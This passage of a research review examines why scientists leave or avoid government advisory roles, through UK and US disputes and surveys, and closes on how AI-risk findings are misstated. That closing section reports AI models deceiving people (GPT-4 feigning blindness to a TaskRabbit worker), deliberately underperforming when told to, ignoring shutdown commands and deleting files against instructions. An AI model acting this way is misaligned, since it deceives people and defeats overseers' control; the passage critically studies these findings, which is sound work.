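Neither Nutt nor Johnson accused the other of misquoting the science. The government had openly rejected the council's advice on cannabis and ecstasy, as it was entitled to do, and then dismissed Nutt as chairman for repeating that advice in public. The nearest thing to misrepresentation was Johnson's reply to Nutt's horse-riding comparison. The Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs* quotes Johnson calling the comparison political rather than scientific, and saying that few children in his constituency were in danger of falling off a horse while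 thousands were at risk from drugs. Johnson was talking about how many people are exposed to each danger, whereas Nutt had compared how dangerous each activity is for someone who does it.

Seven members of the council resigned over the next five months (newspapers often said eight, but that included Nutt). The chemist Les King and the pharmacist Marion Walker resigned within two days in protest at Nutt's dismissal. On 10 November the remaining members met Johnson and asked how the government would treat independent advice in future. Simon Campbell, John Marsden and Ian Ragan then resigned because Johnson could not give them the assurances they wanted. This account comes from the resignation letter of a sixth member, the veterinary anaesthetist Polly Taylor (*Drug adviser Dr Polly Taylor's full resignation letter from the ACMD*).

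Taylor had agreed to wait while the government drew up rules on scientific advice. The rules appeared in March 2010 and required "mutual trust" between ministers and advisers. Taylor objected that a minister could use this requirement to dismiss someone who had followed the code of practice perfectly, and resigned after nine years on the council.

She resigned just as the council was about to recommend a ban on mephedrone, a stimulant that was then legal. Her letter does not mention mephedrone, and the main text of The Independent's *Drug ban chaos after resignation of adviser* correctly links her resignation to the new rules. But a list of departures in the same article wrongly gives the ban as her reason.

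Eric Carlin, who managed drug prevention services, did leave over mephedrone a few days later. In his letter to Johnson, he complained that members had hurried their decision so that the chair could meet Johnson in time for a round of press announcements, and that he had still not seen the final version of the report. He also criticised the council itself for its lack of interest in prevention. Carlin had stayed on when Nutt was sacked to see whether things improved. But another member, quoted anonymously in a BBC story preserved by News Sniffer, a website that archives changes to news articles, had felt "properly consulted" about mephedrone and under no pressure from politicians or the media.

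The resignations did not change the policy. A Home Office spokesman called Carlin's departure regrettable and said the ban would go ahead. But the resignations left the council close to its legal minimum of 20 members. The Independent listed 21 remaining, so two more resignations would have left the council unable to function until ministers appointed someone. Nutt went on to chair a new body outside government, the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs.

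Many people said at the time that the Nutt affair would put other scientists off advising the government. *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009), from the think tank Civitas, found no good reason to expect this. The government did fill the council's seats. Les Iversen, an Oxford pharmacologist who was already a member, became interim chair in January 2010 and permanent chair a year later. The Home Office's *Appointment of the chair and nine new members to the Advisory Council* announced nine more unpaid recruits, including a clinical toxicologist and a professor of clinical pharmacology, and put the total membership at 25. These appointments show that some scientists were still willing to serve, but not who declined to apply, or whether the new members would have been as ready as the old ones to contradict a home secretary.

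### Michelle Donelan and the research funder

The 2023 dispute concerned advisers to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body that distributes government money for research, rather than advisers to a minister. On 26 October one of UKRI's branches, Research England, named a new advisory group on equality, diversity and inclusion. Two days later the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, posted a letter to UKRI on social media, expressing "disgust and outrage" at the appointments and asking it to close the group.

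Donelan's letter named two academics. Kate Sang, of Heriot-Watt University, had shared a *Guardian* article about government plans to crack down on support for Hamas in the UK, and called it "disturbing". Donelan presented this as sympathy or support for Hamas. Kamna Patel, of University College London, had reposted a message that condemned violence on both sides and referred to Israeli "genocide and apartheid". Donelan called such posts extremist. Neither accusation concerned the academics' research, but the one against Sang was still misrepresentation, because it attributed to her a view she had not expressed.

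UKRI's chief executive, Ottoline Leyser (2023), replied that she was "deeply concerned" about the issues Donelan had raised. UKRI suspended the group and began an investigation. Most of the academics who then resigned from roles at UKRI were peer reviewers with no connection to the group. At least seven had resigned by 2 November, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI pledges commitment to free speech amid equality body row* (2023). On 7 November the University and College Union asked its members to resign, and a day later Research Professional News' *Funder unaware of potential impact of mass quitting on grant timelines* put the number at "scores". Some of the later resignations may therefore have been prompted as much by the union's campaign as by a private judgement about risk.

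Those who gave their reasons tended to be at least as angry with UKRI as with Donelan. The National's *University union calls for reinstatement of academics in Gaza free speech row* (2023) reports that Tanja Bueltmann, a historian, objected to a minister singling out individuals when there were proper procedures for complaints. But NewsClick's *Researchers Quit UK Funding Agency Amid Israel-Hamas war* reports that Laura Kelly, another historian, said UKRI had "bowed to government pressure".

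Chemistry World (2023) quoted an academic who was limiting her role instead, which people seldom say on the record. Rachel Oliver, a materials scientist at Cambridge, thought UKRI had been right to investigate but wrong to suspend the whole group. She would be "very reluctant" to take on more duties until it published clear guidelines on what its advisers could say in public. If the investigation went against Sang, she doubted she would take up the work again. The work was essentially voluntary, so she saw no reason to risk abuse and damage to her career for it. This is close to the calculation in the simple model of the choice, since the benefit to her was modest and even a moderate risk was enough to put her off.

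Others were more sympathetic to the funder. Kieron Flanagan, who studies science policy at Manchester, said a review was one of the few ways UKRI could assert its autonomy, although he thought the suspension was a mistake. Nick Hillman, who runs a higher education think tank, thought a pause was the best option and that UKRI could have avoided the row by checking the appointees more carefully beforehand.

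In March 2024 the investigation cleared the group. UKRI's *Outcome of investigation* reported no breach of the group's terms of reference and no sharing of extremist material, and UKRI invited the members back. Donelan withdrew the accusation against Sang, and her department paid Sang £15,000 without admitting liability. Legal costs brought the total to more than £34,000, according to the BBC's *Michelle Donelan's libel bills cost taxpayers £34,000*. EdCentral reports that Donelan later told a House of Lords committee she could have raised her concerns in confidence.

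Sang and Patel resigned anyway. Patel chaired the group, and her letter gives the most detailed account of motive in any of the eight disputes. Times Higher Education's *UKRI panel chair resigns over handling of Donelan accusations* (2024) printed it in full in June. Her main complaint was that UKRI had investigated her without telling her the specific accusations or the evidence, and had then not apologised. She mentioned only near the end that Donelan had misquoted her. She wrote that if she stayed on as chair, people would take it to mean that UKRI had acted reasonably. Research England's head, Jessica Corner, replied that the organisation had followed good governance and accepted that some people would have handled the complaint differently.

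Patel also objected to a plan to publish the group's advice. Publishing it would have made misquotations easier to correct, but Patel feared it would also give hostile politicians and journalists more to attack and keep members from advising frankly. Whether an adviser favours publication probably depends on whether they are more worried about being misquoted or being targeted.

The drilling reviewers received an explicit correction within a week and kept helping. Patel left after waiting months for an apology that never came. Two cases can't establish that apologies keep advisers from leaving, especially since an accusation of extremism damages an academic far more than a false impression that they support a drilling ban. But in both cases, the people concerned seem to have cared a great deal about what the responsible body did after the original statement.

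### Four more disputes

The UK set up its Committee on Radioactive Waste Management in 2003 to recommend what to do with nuclear waste. Keith Baverstock, who had led radiation protection work at the World Health Organization, alleged that the committee was incompetent. Ministers rejected the allegation and dismissed him in April 2005. The environment department said he had contributed too little to the committee's objectives, according to *Science lost in PR, nuclear duo warn* (Baty). David Ball, a professor of risk management, resigned, mainly because he thought the committee was neglecting science. He also said the department was victimising Baverstock for speaking out. In *Vox pop is no substitute for scientific expertise* (2006), Ball described the post as the job he had been training for all his life. He had written to the chairman and a minister before deciding the situation was beyond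 hope.

*Blair accused of nuclear waste 'cover-up'* (Brown, 2007) reports that David Miliband, the environment secretary, then told Labour MPs that Ball had resigned for "personal reasons", which Ball called misleading. Official statements about why advisers leave are therefore weak evidence of their motives. In a letter to a newspaper, Baverstock and Ball told any independent scientist thinking of advising the UK government, "don't, unless you are happy to be lied to". They added that colleagues had sympathised but given them little help, because so many depended on government funding.

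The committee carried on and recommended burying the waste, after consulting more than 200 technical experts, according to Physics World's *Nuclear waste should be buried*. But the two men had a point about its expertise. The Royal Society's *The long-term management of radioactive waste* (2006) called for a successor body with much stronger scientific capacity.

Chris Landsea, a US government hurricane specialist, withdrew from work on the IPCC's next report after accusing a colleague of overstatement. The colleague, Kevin Trenberth, had invited him to write about Atlantic hurricanes, then spoke at a press conference in October 2004 under the headline that global warming was likely to continue spurring more intense hurricane activity. *IPCC hurricane specialist resigns* (Landsea), a repost of Landsea's open letter of January 2005, said that research showed no reliable long-term trend in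 hurricanes and that Trenberth had used the IPCC's authority to say otherwise. The IPCC's leaders answered that Trenberth had spoken as an individual.

In *Kevin Trenberth On Developments Related To Landsea* (2008), Trenberth denied blaming the 2004 hurricane season on global warming and said he had stressed natural variability. He also pointed out that Landsea was one of 66 contributing authors to the chapter, had been asked for only about half a page, and so had no membership to resign from. An independent account, *Storm Watch* (Schneider, 2005), partly supports both men. Trenberth had not explicitly attributed the Florida hurricanes to warming, but some of his remarks were easy to misconstrue, and the moderator had introduced him as a lead author of the forthcoming IPCC report. Trenberth remained a lead author and cited later studies that found hurricanes growing more intense, though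 Landsea and others disputed them. Landsea withdrew only from the IPCC and continued to publish on the subject in journals, where the dispute continued.

In July 2025 the US Energy Department published a review of climate science by five researchers chosen by the energy secretary, Chris Wright. The review played down the dangers of greenhouse gases, and the Environmental Protection Agency cited it the same day in a proposal to drop the legal basis for regulating them. Several scientists whose papers were cited said the review misrepresented their work. Zeke Hausfather complained that it used one figure from the supplementary material of his 2019 paper to cast doubt on climate models, though the paper had found that the models performed well. Ben Santer, whom industry had attacked over the IPCC's report 30 years earlier, made a similar complaint about his research on the upper atmosphere.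 In September more than 85 scientists published a rebuttal of over 400 pages. Wright disbanded the group of five that month, while environmental organisations were suing over how he had formed it.

Hausfather and Santer were not advising the department, so they had no role to give up. Their experience weakens one argument for staying away from government, because a politician can misrepresent any published paper, even if its author has never met an official. The relevant risk for an expert considering an advisory role is the extra misrepresentation that comes with it. This may be quite small for a well-known climate scientist, but it may be nearly the whole risk for a researcher whose work no politician has heard of.

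The last dispute concerns the committee that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members and named eight new ones within days. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which had long sent a representative to the committee's meetings, boycotted the new members' first meeting, saying that it would not lend its name or expertise to a politicised system. It continued to publish its own vaccine recommendations for children. That summer the government excluded the Academy and other medical organisations from the committee's working groups.

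One of Kennedy's appointees, vice chair Robert Malone, also left. In 2026 he announced online that the committee had been disbanded, but soon retreated from the claim after a health department spokesman called it "baseless speculation". He then resigned. In BioSpace's *After Speaking out of Turn, Malone Steps Down From Vaccine Committee*, he accuses the spokesman of "trashing" him to the press and says he dislikes drama and has better things to do. The public contradiction upset him, but the spokesman was correcting a mistaken announcement, not misstating his advice. Malone's remark about better things to do could also mean he was simply tired of the work.

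### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Going by Corbyn's figures, 30 people were left on the council after Nutt's dismissal in the UK drugs dispute. Seven of them, just under a quarter, resigned. That share isn't a sound estimate of how many advisers leave when a government mistreats science, because we know about this council as a result of the resignations. Suppose ministers misquote 1,000 advisers, and ten resign in public while the other 990 grumble and carry on. A search of newspaper archives would find ten disputes, all ending in resignation, although the true rate was 1 per cent. Advisers who quietly accept misrepresentation leave no record, so we can't use famous cases to estimate how often it drives experts away.

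The archives could also make the problem look too small, because they don't include quiet refusals either. The council's figures are slightly uncertain too. Thirty members minus seven leaves 23, but The Independent named only 21. The other two may have reached the end of their terms, or one of the counts may be wrong.

The cases are better evidence about why scientists left. Misrepresentation on its own explains few of the departures. The drilling reviewers were the most clearly misrepresented, yet they went on helping. The largest waves of resignations came after colleagues were punished or suspended. Landsea's case comes closest to a withdrawal caused by overstatement, but he blamed another scientist.

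| Dispute | What provoked it | Who left | Main reasons given | Successors | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drilling report, 2010 | A summary implied that reviewers backed a moratorium | Nobody; the review was over | None | Not needed | Written correction and apologies within weeks |
| L'Aquila, 2009–2015 | An official's reassurance, then manslaughter convictions | The commission's president and at least two others | Impossible to advise under threat of prosecution | The commission continued | Higher courts cleared the six scientists but not the official |
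| UK drugs council, 2009–2010 | Dismissal of Nutt for public criticism | Seven resigned | Nutt's dismissal; lack of assurances; new rules; rushed advice | New chair and nine recruits in 2011; 25 members in all | New rules on scientific advice; the mephedrone ban went ahead |
| UK research funder, 2023–2024 | Donelan's accusations and the group's suspension | Scores of reviewers and others; later Patel and Sang | The funder gave in to pressure; no apology | Unknown | Group cleared; accusation against Sang withdrawn; £15,000 damages |
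| UK radioactive waste committee, 2005 | Dismissal of Baverstock after he criticised the committee | Ball | Victimisation of Baverstock; neglect of science | Unknown; the committee finished its work | Royal Society called for a more scientific successor |
| IPCC hurricane section, 2005 | Trenberth's remarks to the press | Landsea | Overstatement in the IPCC's name; complaints brushed aside | Unknown; 66 people contributed to the chapter | Trenberth kept his role |
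| US Energy Department climate review, 2025 | Cited scientists said it misrepresented their papers | Nobody; they were not advisers | None | Not needed | Long public rebuttal; Wright disbanded the group |
| US vaccine committee, 2025–2026 | Dismissal of all 17 members; later a public contradiction of Malone | The paediatricians' academy; Malone | Politicisation; for Malone, criticism in the press and "drama" | Eight new members within days of the dismissals; Malone's successor unknown | The academy kept issuing its own vaccine advice |

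## What do surveys and interviews show about scientists' willingness to advise?

Most scientists who advise governments never quarrel with them in public, so newspapers have little reason to write about them. Since 2018, several research teams have asked scientists what advising is like, mostly people who worked on the COVID-19 pandemic. The answers are less gloomy than the famous disputes would suggest. None of the teams reports whether the scientists would agree to advise again, which would be the most useful thing to know.

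### Interviews with pandemic advisers

Colman and colleagues, who recorded the Dutch adviser's complaint about the prime minister, invited 84 official COVID-19 advisers in Belgium, the Netherlands, the UK, Sweden and Germany to be interviewed. They interviewed 21 of them, a quarter, between December 2020 and April 2021. Three others agreed but could not find a time, and another three agreed but withdrew because they worried about being identified.

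The researchers had promised to reveal nothing about each participant except their country, and they let participants check the draft and their own quotations before publication. Even so, three of the 27 people who had first agreed to take part withdrew because they decided the risk was too great. Colman and colleagues don't report whom the three were afraid of. It could have been a minister, an employer or the strangers who were sending scientists death threats. Their withdrawal also doesn't show that they had stopped advising, since they may have been willing to advise but unwilling to talk about it.

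Some of the 21 who did talk felt politicians used them to justify decisions, especially unpopular restrictions, or presented a policy as if it rested on science alone. Most were frustrated when a government ignored their advice, but they accepted that politicians had to decide. One British adviser described a clear scientific consensus for lockdown measures that "just don't happen", then added that ministers were elected and faced other pressures. The advisers had joined out of a sense of responsibility and found the work rewarding. They also thought relations had improved as politicians learned more about scientific methods and the scientists learned to write clearer recommendations.

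Scientists were therefore often willing to serve even when their advice was misrepresented. In the simple model of the choice, these advisers faced a fairly high *m*, the chance that their advice is misrepresented. But a pandemic also makes *B*, the value of good advice, about as high as it ever gets. Scientists who put up with a prime minister's excuses while thousands of people were dying might not do so when advising on something less urgent, such as fishing quotas.

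Some advisers kept quiet when governments departed from their advice because they wanted to stay on good terms with officials, avoid political arguments and protect public trust in the measures. Others went to the media, usually stressing that they spoke for themselves and not for their board. One British adviser wrote an article calling for schools to reopen. Nobody in the published interviews describes resigning, but the interviewers asked mainly about the advisers' new duties, their fellow scientists, their influence on policy and their dealings with the public.

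The Dutch adviser who objected to the prime minister's remark also admitted that the board had held "endless discussions" about wearing face masks in the street, and that it had drawn up its advice under strong public pressure while believing there was very little evidence for the practice. A politician who quoted this advice accurately would still have passed on something firmer than the scientists believed, and a study that looked only for misquotation would miss the discrepancy.

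The 21 interviewees were also rather secure in their careers, since 19 were full professors. The research team found 13 of them through its own network or introductions. In the four countries where the team relied mostly on such contacts, 14 of the 31 people invited gave an interview. In the UK, where all the interviewees came from membership lists on government websites, only 7 of 53 did. British advisers may have been more wary, or they may simply have ignored an email from a stranger. Many of those invited had automatic replies saying they were busy with scientific boards and unlikely to respond.

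Braun, Sell and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No One Truth*, asked German advisers similar questions after the pandemic. They identified six temporary committees that had advised the national government or one of five state governments between 2021 and 2023. They wrote to 60 members. Twelve agreed to an interview in April or May 2024, but one turned out not to have sat on the right kind of committee, which left 11.

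Five of the 11 called the work meaningful and positive. The interviewer did not ask everyone the same questions, so the other six were not necessarily unhappy. Like some of Colman and colleagues' advisers, one member thought politicians used the committees to look better, presenting unpopular measures as the experts' advice and popular ones as their own decisions. Someone could check this claim against ministers' speeches. Another member called the national committee a "show commission" meant to appease the public.

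Braun and colleagues compare two disillusioned committee members to "restrained scholars", a type from an earlier German study who withdraw from public or scientific debate after discovering the limits of expert advice. This is the closest either set of interviews comes to linking bad treatment with withdrawal, but it isn't very close. The comparison is the researchers' own, and it concerns taking part in debates, not accepting a seat on a committee. The committees had also finished their work, so neither member could have resigned.

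The two disillusioned members are probably the two critics quoted above. If so, the futility of their work may have bothered them as much as its misuse. The member who thought politicians were trying to look better also said the government dissolved the committee before it could finish its evaluations, because another subject had become more pressing. An adviser in that position might well decline next time, and both the misuse and the futility would be good reasons.

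The German sample may not be representative. Five of the 11 interviewees had served in the state of Thuringia, where the committee published statements that set out how far scientists disagreed on a question. According to one member, politicians who departed from a unanimous view had to give stronger reasons. That probably made misrepresentation harder, so the Thuringians may have had a better experience than advisers elsewhere. Nobody from two of the six committees took part. The interviews also came soon after the release of previously unpublished crisis minutes from Germany's public health agency, and Braun and colleagues suspect that this led some members to stress the positive side of their work.

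### US government scientists and political interference

The largest survey of scientists about political interference covers government employees, not outside advisers. In February and March 2018, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Iowa State University emailed 63,248 people at 16 US federal agencies and received 4,211 responses, a rate of 6.67 per cent (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020, *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration*).

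The paper concentrates on the agencies with the most responses. The figures below are percentages of those who answered each question.

| Agency | Political interests hinder science-based decisions | Avoided climate change work or the phrase, without orders to | Agency follows its scientific integrity policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 83 | 31 | 46 |
| Interior Department agencies | 58 | 26 | 76 |
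| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | 48 | 5 | 87 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | 42 | 16 | 79 |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 32 | Not asked | 80 |

These scientists all worked under the same president, but their experiences differed widely between agencies. At the EPA, 60 per cent named the influence of political appointees as one of the greatest barriers to science-based decisions, compared with 10 per cent at the FDA. Several FDA scientists praised their commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, and one was pleasantly surprised by how much he cared about the science. An expert considering an advisory role may therefore learn more from who runs the department than from which party is in power.

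The figures on climate change are the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring self-censorship. Across four agencies, just over 600 respondents agreed that they had avoided working on climate change or using the phrase, although nobody had told them to. The question did not separate respondents who avoided the work from those who avoided only the phrase. A scientist who writes "extreme weather" in a project title but takes the same measurements as before has lost very little, while one who stops taking the measurements has deprived the government of evidence.

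Goldman and colleagues know of officials at the EPA, NOAA and the Fish and Wildlife Service who told staff not to take the survey, although leaders at the EPA and NOAA had encouraged it. Some respondents wrote that they or their colleagues would not feel comfortable filling it in. Other explanations for the low response include fear of email scams and the number of other surveys that federal employees were receiving. The Union of Concerned Scientists is a campaign group, so people who shared its views may have been keener to reply.

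These pressures work in opposite directions, and at such a low response rate either could push the survey result far from the true figure. Suppose that 20 per cent of an agency's scientists are angry about interference. If 15 per cent of the angry ones answer and 5 per cent of the others do, the response rate is 7 per cent, and 43 per cent of the answers come from angry scientists. If fear instead keeps the angry ones quiet, so that only 2.5 per cent of them answer and 8 per cent of the others do, the response rate is still about 7 per cent. But angry scientists then supply only 7 per cent of the answers, although they still make up 20 per cent of the agency's scientists.

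The comparison over time has the same difficulty. In 2015, 24 per cent of EPA respondents disagreed that they could openly raise concerns about the agency's work without fear of retaliation. By 2018 the share had risen to 44 per cent, but the number of people giving that answer had halved, from 382 to 191, because far fewer EPA staff answered the question. Fear of retaliation may well have grown, possibly by more than the figures suggest if the most frightened staff did not respond. But some of the increase in the share could also have come from contented staff losing interest in the survey.

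Goldman and colleagues warn that their results do not represent federal scientists in general. None of the ten questions they analysed was about plans to leave. The survey is good evidence that hundreds of government scientists saw politics interfering with science, and that many of them were still in their jobs when they reported it.

### An experiment on giving policy advice

Between December 2022 and January 2023, Bienzeisler (2025, *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers*) surveyed scientists outside government about advice. All of them had published research on COVID-19 in medical journals. Only 6 per cent of the US scientists and 9 per cent of the German scientists approached took part, which left 205 and 174 respectively for the analysis.

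Most of the scientists surveyed seemed willing, in principle, to help. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of about 5.5 to the statement that they used their expert knowledge to justify necessary steps. They were divided over whether they took care not to give political advice, with averages just below the midpoint of 4 in both countries.

Bienzeisler sorted the scientists into four groups according to how they saw their public role. The largest, at 45 per cent, held moderate views on everything. Another 29 per cent thought their expertise should guide policy but kept away from politics, and 14 per cent openly fought for their political convictions. The remaining 12 per cent also avoided politics and were the least inclined to think that their expertise should settle what governments do. Scientists who avoid politics are not necessarily unwilling to advise, since someone who dislikes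 political fights might be comfortable on a technical committee and do excellent work there.

The survey also contained an experiment in which each scientist read about one of three invented research projects. In one, the results suggested that COVID-19 had become endemic, meaning that the virus and immunity to it were both widespread. In another, the results suggested that it had not. The third description included no particular result. The scientists then advised the researchers on how to present the work to the public, and rated the importance of aims such as supporting political decisions and warning society against wrong ones.

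At the time, both countries were arguing about whether to keep measures such as mask mandates. Scientists who wanted to end them might have been keener to publicise the result that the disease was endemic, and those who wanted to keep them might have preferred the opposite result. Bienzeisler expected this bias but did not find it. The average importance rating stayed between 4.90 and 5.26 in all six combinations of country and description, and the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Scientists' own views on the measures did not change how they responded to the different results. Open advocates were keener than the others to publicise the work, regardless of what it had found.

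This result is reassuring about scientists' honesty, but the experiment didn't test whether misrepresentation puts them off. It varied what the research had found but not what a politician might do with the finding, so every participant faced the same risk of misquotation. It also asked people to advise imaginary colleagues, which had no consequences for them. Bienzeisler had planned for enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could have missed a small one.

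Bienzeisler considered whether only the researchers most eager to engage with the public had replied, and found little evidence of this. In the previous year, 38 per cent of the Americans and 21 per cent of the Germans had issued a position statement. But most had spoken to a newspaper (65 per cent of the Americans and 52 per cent of the Germans). Researchers who avoid policy altogether may also be underrepresented, since they would have had little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it.

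### Abuse after speaking to the media

In 2021 *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had talked about COVID-19 in the media or on social media. *Covid experts get violent threats after speaking out on pandemic* (Times Higher Education, 2021) reports that 22 per cent had received threats of physical or sexual violence, 15 per cent had received death threats, and six people said they had been physically attacked. Thirty per cent believed their reputation had suffered, yet 85 per cent described their dealings with the media as always or mostly positive.

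Those two sets of answers are compatible, because a scientist can have a pleasant interview with a careful journalist and then receive abuse from people who watched it. More than a quarter of the respondents always or usually received abusive comments or personal attacks after speaking about COVID-19. Those who received them most often were also the most likely to say that the experience had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media again.

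This is the clearest link between bad treatment and unwillingness in any of the surveys, but it concerns harassment. A death threat is frightening even if the sender understood the research and hated the finding. Misrepresentation can happen without any threat, as when a minister politely thanks a scientist for supporting a policy that the scientist never recommended. In the *Nature* results, frequent abuse goes with reluctance, but we can't assume that a misleading quotation would have the same effect.

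Misrepresentation by politicians could lead to threats from the public, however. Several advisers in Colman and colleagues' study complained that journalists and some politicians had linked particular scientists to particular decisions, so that the public held the scientists responsible. One British adviser had received so many death threats that they went to the police. Colman and colleagues did not trace any threat back to a politician's remark, but a minister who claims to be doing whatever a board advises might direct public anger at its members, which could harm them far more than embarrassment among colleagues.

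The *Nature* survey was also about media work, not advising. A scientist who gives up television can still sit on a committee or talk to an official by phone, and may have more time to do so. Many of the advisers Colman and colleagues studied did something similar when they avoided commenting on political decisions but kept serving on their boards. Abuse might push some experts out of public life and into private advice, where they would be safer from strangers but would have no published record to point to if a minister misquoted them.

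Van Noorden (2021), then features editor at *Nature*, explains in *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic* how the journal found its respondents. *Nature* and science media centres in several countries emailed invitations, and scientists chose whether to reply. The media centres put scientists in touch with journalists, so their contacts had mostly been willing to speak to the press at some point. People with bad experiences to report may have been especially keen to answer, while anyone whom abuse had already driven out of public life might have ignored an email from a media centre. Van Noorden does not claim that the respondents were typical.

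Scientists' reluctance could also partly explain why they report more abuse. Those who never much liked talking to journalists may be more likely to notice and remember nasty comments than those who enjoy it. The survey asked everyone only once, so it could not show whether people became less willing after the abuse began.

### What AI researchers have been asked

The surveys of AI researchers are bigger but less helpful on this question. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a team at University College London (UCL) reports on what it believes to be the largest such survey. The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had recently written papers on AI and related subjects, and in June and July 2024 it invited a random sample of 99,516 of them to take part. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the final analysis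 covered 4,260.

The team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. Of those invited, 5.3 per cent finished it and 4.3 per cent were included in the analysis. A similar survey of AI scientists also had a low response rate, at 8 per cent. But the results leave out about 95,000 of the invited researchers, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume that the people who replied differ somewhat from the rest.

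The published questions about government are mainly about funding and regulation. The team asked how governments should change their funding for different kinds of AI research, and whether regulators should consider how AI affects different groups of people. It also asked whether people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, and two thirds agreed. None of the questions in the paper is about whether respondents had ever advised a government, had turned down an invitation or would accept one.

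The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's longer report on the same survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists 13 main findings, including researchers' views on training data, who sets research priorities and when to involve the public. None is about willingness to advise governments. The team may have asked about it and found nothing worth listing, but neither publication's main results include a relevant figure.

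The closest evidence comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. About 5 per cent named hype, another 5 per cent the public's poor understanding of AI, and 4 per cent regulation, whether too much, too little or badly designed. One person worried about "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions". It is hard to guess whether such a person would agree to advise a government in order to correct the misconceptions, or refuse because they expected their own words to become part of the hype.

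The UCL survey also provides little information about AI safety researchers in particular. About 3 per cent of the answers to the open question concerned existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Another 4 per cent concerned keeping AI systems under control and in line with human values. Together these answers came from at most about 275 people, who were not necessarily safety researchers, and a safety researcher could equally have named misuse or misinformation. The answers are also from mid-2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then.

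O'Donovan and colleagues describe four other surveys of AI researchers and experts, none of which, by their account, measured willingness to advise. One collected forecasts from 2,778 people, and another asked 475 members of a professional association about the direction of their field. A third studied how 2,352 AI scientists weighed risks against benefits. The fourth, by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts and included questions on governance and responsibility. Pew's finding that experts and the public both wanted more regulation comes closest to measuring willingness to advise, but many people want better rules without wanting to help draft them.

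One small study did focus on AI safety. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about when human-level AI might arrive, how it could go wrong and what the field should do about it. Promoting sensible regulation was one of the most common answers to how the field might prevent a disaster, and past neglect of policy was a common theme when he asked about the field's mistakes. At least some of these experts therefore wanted their field to be more involved with governments. The standard questions did not cover advising governments, however, so it is unclear whether the experts would do that work themselves.

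McLean chose the participants partly for their varied opinions and backgrounds and partly because they were easy to find. He also approached staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential AI safety organisation with some distinctive views, but none was available. Several interviewees criticised the institute, and he had little chance to hear its side. With only 17 interviews, the absence of one such group could change the overall picture considerably.

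### The people who refused

Many of these studies record what people said and seldom check it against what they did. An adviser may complain bitterly to an interviewer and still accept the next appointment, and a scientist who swears never to work with ministers may agree when asked. None of the teams followed the same people before and after a politician misquoted them. The studies that found reluctance did not separate fear of misrepresentation from workload, abuse or a feeling that nobody was listening. These faults make it hard to measure how misrepresentation affects the people who took part.

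An even bigger problem is that people who had refused to advise were unlikely to be invited to take part. Someone who had refused to join Belgium's pandemic board would not have been on its membership list, so Colman and colleagues would have had no reason to invite them. The German researchers also worked from lists of committee members. Larger samples would not help, because every additional name would come from the same kind of list.

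Interviews with members of government advisory boards miss the scientists who refused to join. Suppose a government invites 100 scientists, 40 refuse because they expect ministers to misquote them, and the government finds 40 others who don't mind. Researchers who later interviewed the board members would hear much the same thing as if all 100 had accepted. Members would grumble a little about politicians, generally accept that politicians decide, and express a good deal of satisfaction with the work. They might even sound happier than the original 100 would have, because the people who cared most about misquotation would be missing. The 40 who refused would not even count towards the response rate.

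## How have findings about AI risk been misstated in politics?

Researchers deciding whether to advise a government have to guess how likely others are to misrepresent their work. AI safety researchers can look at how officials, campaigners and journalists have treated published findings. Some have exaggerated the findings and others have played them down. Many have also made criticisms that researchers may dislike but that misrepresent nobody.

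### Why these findings are easy to get wrong

Many of the best-known findings come from scenarios that researchers built to see whether a model would misbehave. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so watching ordinary use is a slow way to find out what could go wrong. A researcher might instead give the model a goal and then tell it that someone plans to stop it from reaching that goal. The result shows only what the model did under that pressure and with those options, but people tend to leave out these conditions when they shorten the finding for a speech or a headline.

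In 2023, OpenAI reported that its GPT-4 model had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had pretended to be blind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that retellings usually omit the role of a researcher, who suggested TaskRabbit and, because the model could not browse the web, did the browsing for it. The lie to the worker is still worth knowing about, but a model that thinks of hiring a stranger is more worrying than one that takes up the suggestion.

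Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute, so this criticism comes from government scientists who take the risks seriously. They want researchers to separate capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models obeyed. A politician who announced that "AI systems hide their abilities from testers" would be presenting obedience to an instruction as a tendency to deceive.

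The vocabulary makes this worse. AI researchers define "scheming" as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, but to most people the word implies wishes and a guilty conscience. Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two. If it were told to finish some sums and to shut itself down, the same wavering could become a story about an AI that refuses to die. The comparison may go a little too far, since a model that ignores a shutdown command, unlike one that recommends the wrong dessert, is a practical problem whatever we call it.

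Accurate statements about rare events can also give the public different impressions. Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) deletes files against instructions in one session out of 10,000, and people run a million sessions a day. One minister could say that this almost never happens, and another that it happens 100 times a day. Both would be right, but neither would have told the public much about how serious the deletions were.

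### The blackmail experiment

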